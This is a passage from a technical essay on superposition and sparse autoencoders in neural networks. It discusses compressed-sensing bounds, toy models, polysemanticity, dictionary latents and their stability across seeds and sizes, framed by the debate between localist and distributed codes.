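Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, gives the corresponding result for large layers. Suppose we know m weighted sums of n numbers, and at most k of the numbers are nonzero. If the weights have a suitable structure, we can recover all n numbers when

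m ≥ C k log(n/k),

where C is a constant. The required number of units grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the number of features that could be active. This matches the counting argument, since the number of ways to choose k features from n is roughly (n/k)^k, and its logarithm is k log(n/k).

If k stays fixed, n can therefore grow exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that n grows more slowly in their own setting, where each feature has a fixed probability p of being active, so k is about pn and grows as features are added. The condition becomes m ≥ C n p log(1/p), which means the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of units. Each unit can still support more features when those features are rarer. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula gives about 22 features per unit when p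 is 1% and about 145 when it is 0.1%.

Compressed sensing also assumes a powerful recovery method, which searches for a sparse list of numbers that fits the sums. A network layer applies only one set of weights and one nonlinearity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination of them. Ignoring constants, 100 active features would require on the order of 10,000 units, compared with hundreds for sparse optimization.

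Nonlinear readouts can recover more than linear ones even when only two features share one dimension. If one feature raises the activation and the other lowers it, one ReLU can read the positive part and another the negative part. As the features become sparser, the share of their variance that these two readouts explain approaches 100%. A linear readout can't explain more than half, because it can't distinguish a rise in one feature from a fall in the other.

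Shi and colleagues therefore define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can recover each one within a stated error. A rotated local code can make every unit polysemantic, but it doesn't meet this definition because its directions don't overlap.

### Toy models that learn to share

The triangle shows that sharing can reduce error, but not that training would find such an arrangement. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training small networks on artificial data. Each input x was a list of n features. Each feature was zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into m < n dimensions and tried to reconstruct it:

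h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions and also serve as the readout weights. The bias b can be negative, which removes small amounts of positive crosstalk. Training minimized the squared reconstruction error, with more important features weighted more heavily.

The number of features the network stored, out of five, in two dimensions depended on how sparse they were. When features were usually active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

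In networks with two features and one dimension, a small change in sparsity or importance could abruptly change whether the second feature was left out, shared the dimension with the first, or was the only one represented. In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra.

The researchers measured each feature's share of the space as

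Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension, and the three shares add up to two. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats such shares as a limited budget, in which the capacity for all features together can't exceed the number of dimensions.

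The experiments with correlated features are the most relevant to composition. The networks tended to give features perpendicular directions when they always appeared together, and opposite directions when they never did. In one test, a network with ten dimensions had to represent two groups of ten features, and all the features in a group switched on and off together. The network made the directions within each group perpendicular, and the two groups overlapped. Thorpe's semi-distributed code follows the same pattern, since colors share units with other colors but not with shapes.

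Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature, which they admitted is slightly circular, as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They found that small networks can do some computation in superposition, such as calculating absolute values. This led them to hypothesize that the networks used in practice noisily simulate much larger ones, which represent the same features without interference. If that's right, and each feature has its own neuron in the larger network, the smaller network's distributed code approximates a localist one.

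Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated parts of this work. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between storage strategies looked quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably also occur in real networks, but were much less sure that the geometric shapes would.

### Polysemantic units without a shortage of space

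The toy models offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons, such as the image-recognition neuron cited in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. If a layer has more features than units, some units must respond to more than one feature. But a unit can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough units for its features, either because a local code has been rotated or by chance.

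In 2023, Victor Lecomte and colleagues described the role of chance in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report that became *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024). They trained a network similar to the earlier toy model, but with at least as many hidden units as features, and added an L1 penalty. This penalty grows with the total size of the hidden activations, which encourages the network to represent each feature with a single unit.

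Training starts from random weights, so one unit initially responds to a feature slightly more than the others do. Training strengthens that unit's response, while the penalty drives the other units' weaker responses toward zero. If the same unit has the largest initial response to two features, it may end up representing both.

The expected number of these accidents is easy to estimate. With n features and m units, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair favors the same unit with probability 1/m, so about n²/2m pairs collide. In about half of these collisions, the two features push the unit in opposite directions, and both can stay because the output ReLU can separate them. In the other half, the features interfere, and one or both usually lose the unit. This leaves about n²/4m polysemantic units. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and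 4,096 units, and the results were close to this prediction, which falls from 64 polysemantic units to 4 over that range.

Adding units is therefore an inefficient way to prevent accidental sharing. One unit per feature is enough to make superposition unnecessary, but accidental sharing disappears only as the number of units approaches the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues suggested a more efficient alternative in which a polysemantic unit is duplicated, the outgoing weights of both copies are halved, a little noise is added and training continues. Each copy might then specialize in one of the features.

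The toy network never saw two features at once. A commenter on the report predicted that much of the accidental sharing would disappear if features occurred together often enough, because sharing would then cause errors. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also noted that real networks seldom use an L1 penalty on activations. Their result shows that chance can produce polysemantic units, but not how many of the polysemantic units in large models arose this way.

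Measurement can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that existing measures of superposition don't account for words with several senses. A neuron that responds to *bank* in texts about both rivers and money may seem to combine two unrelated concepts, when it may only be responding to the word.

### Superposition in language models

More direct evidence about large models comes from how their performance improves with size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) controls the amount of superposition in an adapted version of the toy model by changing weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights. Under strong decay, the model represented only the most frequent features. Reversing the rule, so that it kept the length of every feature's direction near 1, made the model represent all the features,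 with overlapping directions.

When superposition was weak, most of the error came from features that the network ignored. The error fell as the network grew, at a rate that depended on how common those features were. When superposition was strong, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies.

The reason is geometric. For ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with ν greater than m, the largest overlap between any two directions must be at least

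√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))).

The triangle reaches this limit exactly, since ν = 3 and m = 2 give ½. When ν is much larger than m, the limit is close to 1/√m, so in a thousand dimensions the typical overlap can be as small as about 0.03. The squared error from crosstalk depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m.

The researchers then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature, and took its direction to be the weights that convert the model's final activation vector into a score for that token. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m. Apart from a component that doesn't depend on size, the prediction error fell as m to the power −0.91 (±0.04), close to the predicted −1.

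Such models represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular. But random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps alone don't show that training arranged the directions efficiently. The agreement in prediction error is more informative, but it could have other causes, because larger models are also deeper and Liu and colleagues didn't model the error from processing in the layers.

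Tokens are also an unusually favorable case for superposition. Only one token comes next, so only one of the features that Liu and colleagues measured can be correct at a time. But features inside the model, such as the language of a text, its subject and the grammatical number of a noun, have to occur together. The scaling results are evidence that language models use superposition at their output, but they don't indicate how many composable features fit into a middle layer.

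Storing features also requires less space than computing with them. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for certain families of sparse true-or-false tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

### What each strategy offers

Hinton and colleagues' main argument for distributed codes was that they allow generalization, such as from chimpanzees to gorillas. This generalization comes from composition, because the two apes share features. The semi-local code generalizes in the same way. A network that learns to avoid red circles by weakening a connection from the red unit also becomes less likely to approach red triangles. In the highly distributed code, a red circle may share more active units with a blue square than with a red triangle, so learning about red circles still affects the response to other objects,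 but not according to their color.

Composition also allows a few units to describe many things. In Feldman's example of six visual properties with ten values each, sixty units, one per value, could describe any of the million combinations. But they couldn't distinguish two things that match on all six properties. Superposition adds a different kind of capacity. It lets a layer store additional features unrelated to the existing ones, but causes crosstalk when those features occur together.

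Olah notes that people sometimes credit distributed representations with both generalization and the ability to store more features than neurons. A network with sparse features can have some of both, but they trade off against each other. The eight-unit layer could store 256 features only if no two ever occurred together, and only 8 if they could occur in any combination. Feldman's compromise of small, overlapping groups of units falls between these extremes. How well it works depends mainly on which features occur together, which the definitions of localist and distributed codes don't specify.

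## Are dictionary features a localist code in a learned basis?

When features outnumber units, no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own axis. Researchers can still look for a larger set of directions, one per feature, and describe each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a set, or dictionary. Its hidden units, called latents, often respond to something recognizable, such as text in Arabic script, so they look like the dedicated units of localist theory.

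### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Ordinary autoencoders compress the input through a narrow hidden layer. A sparse autoencoder usually has a hidden layer wider than the input, but training penalizes it for activating many hidden units at once.

Here the input is h, the activation vector of one layer in the network that researchers want to understand. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE of this form:

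z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector b from the input, uses the matrix E to compute one weighted sum per latent, adds a constant from c to each sum and sets negative results to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a direction dᵢ of length 1, which the decoder multiplies by the latent's activation zᵢ and adds to the reconstruction ĥ. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce the loss over many activation vectors and leaves the original network unchanged.

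The directions need a fixed length. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

For example, suppose the SAE has one latent for each of the three directions at 120 degrees and also uses these directions for its encoder weights. Let b = 0 and let every constant in c be −0.1. For h = (1, 0), the weighted sums are 1, −½ and −½, so the latents are (0.9, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.9, 0). With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. A perfect reconstruction would have a higher loss of 0.2.

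The SAE therefore gets a lower loss by slightly underestimating the feature. If a feature occurs alone with value a, the activation with the lowest loss is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2, so very weak features disappear. Other SAEs limit the number of active latents to k, which doesn't penalize the size of an activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) includes this option in its definition of an SAE.

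The method comes from sparse coding, which researchers developed for data such as images and sound. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) says that people often call the sparse coding hypothesis in neuroscience the "Grandmother Cell" theory, but the two are different. Thorpe's semi-local code, for example, is fairly sparse but has no dedicated unit for each colored shape.

### From thousands of latents to millions

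Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a simple encoder partly because a stronger method might find features that the network itself can't access. Finding the sparsest combination of directions is computationally intractable in general, so the network can't be doing it exactly. The paper argues that a sparse autoencoder's encoder should be about as good as an MLP layer at recovering features, because the two are similar.

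Dictionaries have since become much larger. Grindrod (2026) recounts in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on a version of Claude in 2024. They found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they forced its direction to be strongly active, the model talked only about the bridge and even claimed to be it. Google's Gemma Scope supplies 78 separately trained SAEs for different parts of one small model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin using a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. In this variant, a latent can contribute to the reconstruction of several layers.

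### Testing latents against the localist definitions

Any latent is dedicated to whatever activates it, so calling a dictionary localist means little unless we first specify what kind of thing its latents are supposed to encode. Researchers can do this exactly for artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, provides 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and pairs each latent with the feature it matches best. Language models have no known list of features, so researchers have to use categories they can recognize independently of the dictionary, such as scripts or words.

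The most basic localist requirement is a dedicated unit for each thing. An SAE's architecture doesn't guarantee this, and the evidence is mostly against it. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to strings that decode to ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Page allowed several units to represent the same word, but these latents divide base64 into narrower kinds rather than duplicating one another, and the number of kinds depends on the size of the dictionary.

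Latents can also combine features we would expect to be separate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the network represents red and triangle by perpendicular unit vectors, and both features have value 1. Two separate latents have a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 30% lower.

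This is a local code in Thorpe's sense, with one unit for each combination. Bricken and colleagues used the same term for the hundred or more latents in one of their dictionaries that each respond mainly to the word *the* in a particular context, such as physics. They considered two explanations. The penalty may be splitting up a compositional code in which *the* and physics are separate features, or the network may really have a feature for the combination because sharp predictions require one. If the two features were separate and each added its own contribution to the scores for the next token, the network couldn't give a word an extra boost specifically for *the* in physics. They thought the second explanation was probably at least partly right.

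A large enough dictionary could have one latent for every activation vector in its training data. Its code for those examples would be almost perfectly localist, but we would learn nothing from it about how the network represents them. Dedicated latents are therefore weak evidence about the network unless we can rule out that the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty produced them.

A dedicated unit should also respond to every member of its category, as Bowers's general tulip unit must respond to any tulip. Many latents do not. Bricken and colleagues' main latent for Arabic script did not respond to several instances of the prefix *al-*, meaning "the", but a different Arabic latent responded in exactly those places. Several latents together covered the script better than any one of them did, which is closer to Feldman's small groups of units than to a single dedicated unit.

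The sparsity penalty can create such gaps through what researchers call feature absorption. If one latent represents women's names and another represents the name *Lily*, both should be active for *Lily*. But the SAE can lower the penalty by including the direction for women's names in the *Lily* latent and keeping the general latent inactive. The general latent then represents women's names other than *Lily*.

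These gaps don't show up in the texts that activate a latent, so *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures the probability that the latent also responds to similar texts. For example, a latent might respond only to harmful requests but miss most of them. Studying it would then show how the model handles some harmful requests, but not harmful requests in general.

Whether a latent meets Bowers's condition that a unit doesn't directly contribute to representing anything else depends on what kind of thing is being represented. By construction, a latent always adds the same direction to the reconstruction, whichever other latents are active, but it usually does so for many different tokens. When Grindrod used the 4,096-latent dictionary to examine the word *growing* in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from *Moby-Dick*, four latents were noticeably active. One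 responds to forms of *grow* and another to words ending in *-ing*. The third seems to respond to first-person language and the passage of time, and the fourth to verbs involving the body. Each of these latents also helps represent other words, so the code is distributed for words, even if it is localist for properties such as the ending *-ing*.

Bowers also required that a unit's output be interpretable on its own. Bricken and colleagues tested this by having a language model write a description of each latent, then use the description to predict which tokens the latent made more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. Latents were therefore easier to interpret than neurons, but the predictions were often wrong for both.

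The remaining requirement is that the system uses the unit. Taken literally, latents fail this requirement because they are units of the SAE, not the original network. But the network can still use a latent's direction. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution from the layer's activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed latents at high values, the model generated text that matched the latents' interpretations.

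The latent's effect on the output fitted the inputs that activate it. This is more informative than an effect alone, because changing the activations along almost any direction will change the output somewhat, and the SAE's training didn't use the model's output. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction tested the dictionary as a whole. With 4,096 latents, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, measured by the reduction in loss, and with 131,072 it preserved 94.5%. These results are from a small, one-layer model, in which a direction's effect on the output is much easier to trace than in a deep one.

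### Why a dictionary is not a basis

In linear algebra, a basis is a set of independent directions, and any vector can be written as a combination of them in exactly one way. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't have this property, so it isn't strictly a new set of axes along which the network's code becomes localist.

The three directions at 120 degrees add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three feature values doesn't change the activation vector. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce the same vector. The SAE outputs the first because its values have the smaller sum. If the network had combined all three features with values of (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), the SAE could reconstruct the activation vector perfectly and still give the wrong feature values.

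A real dictionary leaves far more room for such ambiguity. With 4,096 latents and 512 neurons, the latent values can change in at least 4,096 − 512 = 3,584 independent ways without changing the reconstruction. Assuming that only a few latents are active rules out most of the alternatives. But an activation vector can have several possible reconstructions if its features are less sparse than the method assumes, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in their 2022 paper on superposition.

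The choice of directions is also uncertain. Suppose we add three more latents to the three-latent SAE, each pointing opposite to one of the originals. When the first two features are both active, the activation vector is w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. The original latents can reconstruct this vector with a total activation of 2, but the new latent along −w₃ can do so with an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty favors it. That latent then stands for the combination of the first two features. The activation vector doesn't show whether the network treats this combination as one thing or two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise warns against treating an SAE as revealing "the" unique feature basis.

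 *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions the freedom to rescale latents, which fixing the length of the directions removes. The ambiguity about combinations remains.

Smolensky's change of coordinates requires linearly independent patterns, which a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't provide. An SAE instead translates between the two descriptions approximately, using sparsity and a nonlinear encoder. The code with one unit per latent exists in the SAE's hidden layer, not in the original network.

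### A simulated larger network

One hypothesis connects the latents to the original network by treating it as a noisy simulation of a larger one. Elhage and colleagues suggested that someone who knew all the feature directions could "unfold" the original network's activations into those of the larger network. An SAE's latents would then approximate the larger network's neurons, and the localist code would belong to that hypothetical network.

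Experiments on toy models give the hypothesis some support. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that SAEs mostly recovered the original feature values from small networks that stored known features in superposition. But the researchers built the data from a fixed list of features, and it is less clear that a language model has such a list.

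If dictionaries have no correct number of features, it is hard to say which larger network the model is simulating, since a network with one neuron for base64 is different from one with three. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of very specific features, arranged in clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary gives a coarser summary of this set. On this view, dictionaries of different sizes can all be roughly right. They also allowed that there may be no correct number of features, and took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

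Their experiments also raise a problem for the idea that a larger network would be localist. They trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. This can happen because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss. Suppose four features are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. A network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the network predicts correctly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

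A defender of the hypothesis can reply that this network is too small. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss would fall to zero. That is a good reply, but having enough neurons may not prevent sharing in practice, since features can still share neurons by accident, as they did in Lecomte and colleagues' toy networks. The larger network is therefore best understood as an idealization that training a bigger model may not produce.

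### Weak and strong feature hypotheses

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak hypothesis is that networks use directions to represent some or many of their features. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all, or the vast majority, of their features this way. Smith thought the evidence supported the weak hypothesis but considered the strong one much more speculative. Inferring the strong hypothesis from the weak one resembles inferring a localist code from a few dedicated units.

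He identified a further assumption, that each direction has a single meaning which people can understand in isolation. This could be false even if the strong hypothesis is true. A network might, for example, use a direction to count how many times it has repeated some internal step. That direction would have a definite function but might not correspond to anything in the text. A large enough catalog of interpretable features would completely describe the model only if both the strong hypothesis and this assumption hold.

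Smith doubted that the world divides naturally into simple concepts that such a catalog could list. The concept *dog* covers many breeds, and it isn't obvious whether a network should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds or for both. A larger dictionary may not settle the question. If a network represents three colors and three shapes with six features, a large dictionary might instead learn one feature for each of the nine combinations.

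Smith's main objection to interpreting latents in isolation is that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. While studying how small language models process relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to carry whether a noun was singular or plural. In the texts that activated them most strongly, many seemed to have a more specific role, and their function in the circuit wasn't obvious. This is a problem for Bowers's condition that a unit's output is interpretable on its own.

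A localist can reply that a trained network's connections are fixed, so a direction's possible uses are fixed too. We could describe a latent by both the inputs that activate it and its effects on later layers, as Bricken and colleagues tried to do. This answers the objection that a latent can't be assigned a stable meaning, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made dedicated units attractive, because we have to know a good deal about the rest of the network to know what the latent means.

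Smith's other objection is that a network may have knowledge without having a feature for it. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he called this tacit representation. For example, a chess program might always move its knights legally because of many separate computations, without any direction that represents the rule. In a later review of his post, Smith wrote that he should have called the strong hypothesis wrong. He asked how a feature understands a concept, if the model understands the concept by activating that feature.

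The last argument works against anyone who uses features to explain understanding, but it is less effective against localism as a theory of coding. The word units in the interactive activation model only have to become active for the right words and affect the rest of the model appropriately. They don't have to understand the words. The possibility of tacit knowledge is more serious, because finding more directions can't show that nothing else contributes to the model's behavior. Smith now sees SAEs mainly as tools for exploration, and thinks far fewer people now believe that they find a model's true variables.

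### Meaning by composition or by relation

Grindrod approaches latents from the philosophy of language and defends holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. Two models with different numbers of dimensions can represent a word as having the same meaning by giving it the same neighbors.

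SAEs suggest an alternative, in which the meaning of a word is a combination of more basic meanings. The vector for *king*, for example, might combine features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. Grindrod argues that an SAE's reconstruction of the vector by adding up features doesn't prove this view correct. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could reuse many of the columns to rebuild other words, but the columns wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings.

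He also argues that the latents we find are poor candidates for basic meanings. A random sample from Gemma Scope included latents for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations. In the *growing* example, the latent for forms of *grow* supplies most of the meaning, leaving little for the others to add. A dictionary of 34 million latents has far more entries than the model has words or tokens, so training puts little pressure on it to find a small set of building blocks. Matryoshka SAEs, a newer method, are designed to make some latents more general, but a sample of those didn't look much like basic meanings either.

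Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units with the same standing as words, and that both belong to a single network of similarity relations. His view requires the features to be countable. There are infinitely many directions between any two latents, so he has to assume that most of them don't correspond to further features. He thinks this is plausible because we wouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

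The comparison with printed columns leaves out the experiments on the model's behavior. Removing the Arabic latent's contribution made Arabic text in particular harder to predict, which is evidence that the latent's direction has a role related to its apparent meaning. This distinguishes the latent from an arbitrary strip of paper, though it doesn't make it a basic part of meaning. Intuitions about salt and air conditioning can't establish that features are countable, either. Bricken and colleagues suggested that some features might form continuous families, in which case the directions between two similar latents could be meaningful too.

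Grindrod's evidence is stronger against composition than against localism. Localism doesn't require a unit for salt to be a building block of other meanings, and very specific latents are closer to dedicated units than general ones are. Localism is also compatible with holism, because a model could have a dedicated unit for every word while the meaning of each word depended on how its unit was related to the others.

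### Directions without units

A defender of distributed coding can accept all the SAE findings about directions and still deny that the directions are units. The Arabic latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the latent's responded to a mixture of other non-English languages. In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda reported repeating the work on another one-layer model. A single neuron could largely account for only 4% of that model's latents, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread over many neurons. These patterns fit the 1986 definition of a distributed representation.

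Removing a feature's direction can also change the readouts of other features, whereas removing a dedicated unit does not change the readouts of other units in the layer. In the 120-degree arrangement, suppose the first two features are active, so that each has a readout of ½. If we subtract the first feature's direction, the second feature's readout rises to 1.

Even a complete list of active latents might leave out part of what the network represents. As in Thorpe's semi-local code, separate latents for colors and shapes wouldn't show which color belongs to which of two objects. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the general question of whether networks have more structure than such a "bag of features" and discusses several ways they could represent relations.

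The best localist reply is that a direction can serve the same function as a unit. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a neuron in the next layer can select a feature by giving the right weights to its inputs. The neuron's weighted sum can be the same whether the feature arrives through one connection or 27. In a transformer's residual stream, the architecture doesn't favor individual units over other directions, so it would be odd to require a feature to have its own unit.

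But the weighted sum also includes crosstalk from other features. An SAE removes some of it by applying a ReLU to each latent, whereas the original network has no separate ReLU for each feature direction. A neuron in the next layer could remove the crosstalk with its own threshold. If that neuron responds only to the selected feature, the network has a dedicated unit for it, which researchers could in principle find without a dictionary. If the neuron responds to several features, the next layer's code for them is also distributed.

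## Do the dictionary's units belong to the network or to the method?

In a localist model, the word unit for *time* exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Latents exist only because researchers trained an SAE, which requires choosing a random starting point, a dictionary size and a way of enforcing sparsity. None of these choices changes the network being studied, so if a latent corresponds to a unit of the network's own code, it should reappear when the choices change.

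If a latent disappears when researchers change an arbitrary setting, it is hard to count it among the network's own units. A latent that reappears isn't proven to belong to the network either, because a method can produce the same error every time.

### Changing the random seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds list their latents in different orders, so researchers have to match the latents before they can compare the runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two SAEs one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. They did the pairing once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder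 weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is demanding because random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost perpendicular.

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose used an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The SAEs had 32,768 latents each and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but they shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that doesn't.

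Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so earlier evidence that latents match between neighboring layers of those models may partly reflect the shared seed.

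The percentage of latents shared between runs doesn't show which latents are reliable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated each latent's reliability by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs, a much higher rate than in the Pythia experiment. But the two experiments used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and this one ignored the encoder weights.

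Removing stable latents, by setting them to zero, also harmed the reconstruction far more than removing unstable ones. It did far more harm to GPT-2's predictions too, when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Unstable latents were active less than half as often, so the researchers had removed four of them for every stable one. Automatically written descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

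More training reduced the unstable share until it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The way the SAE enforces sparsity mattered more. In the table, ReLU refers to an SAE with the L1 penalty described earlier. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance the SAE explains | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
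|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

All three rows describe the same layer of the same network, so the differences in stability must come from the method. The most stable design also left the most variance unexplained. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek, 2026) reports another way to increase stability, which is to add a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the penalty increased the share of latents common to three seeds and roughly doubled the success rate of steering the model with them.

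Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the same Pythia model, using three seeds and three limits on the number of active latents. With 64 active, 64% of the latents reappeared in both other runs. That fell to 56% with 128 active and to only 3% with 256.

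The best single predictor of a latent's stability was neighbor crowding, the average similarity between its direction and the ten nearest directions in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, ranking by crowding put the stable one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for ranking by how often the latents were active. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be more stable, because they thought every run would have to learn an isolated direction, while different runs could learn different directions in a crowded region.

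A crowded latent might also reappear only because another latent happens to lie nearby. To check this, the researchers compared when the latents were active. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best matches had a correlation of at most 0.03. The matched latents were therefore active on the same tokens, as well as pointing in similar directions.

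### Changing the size of the dictionary

A base64 latent in a small dictionary can become three in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. If splitting were the only effect of size, a small dictionary would be a coarse version of a large one, and both could describe the same underlying features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives what they call a canonical set of units, one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

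To test completeness, they moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, using eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2. If adding a latent from the larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the smaller one was missing information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already represents, and should replace its counterparts there rather than be added alongside them. For GPT-2, a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE was a good sign that a latent was new. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE of 768 latents, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

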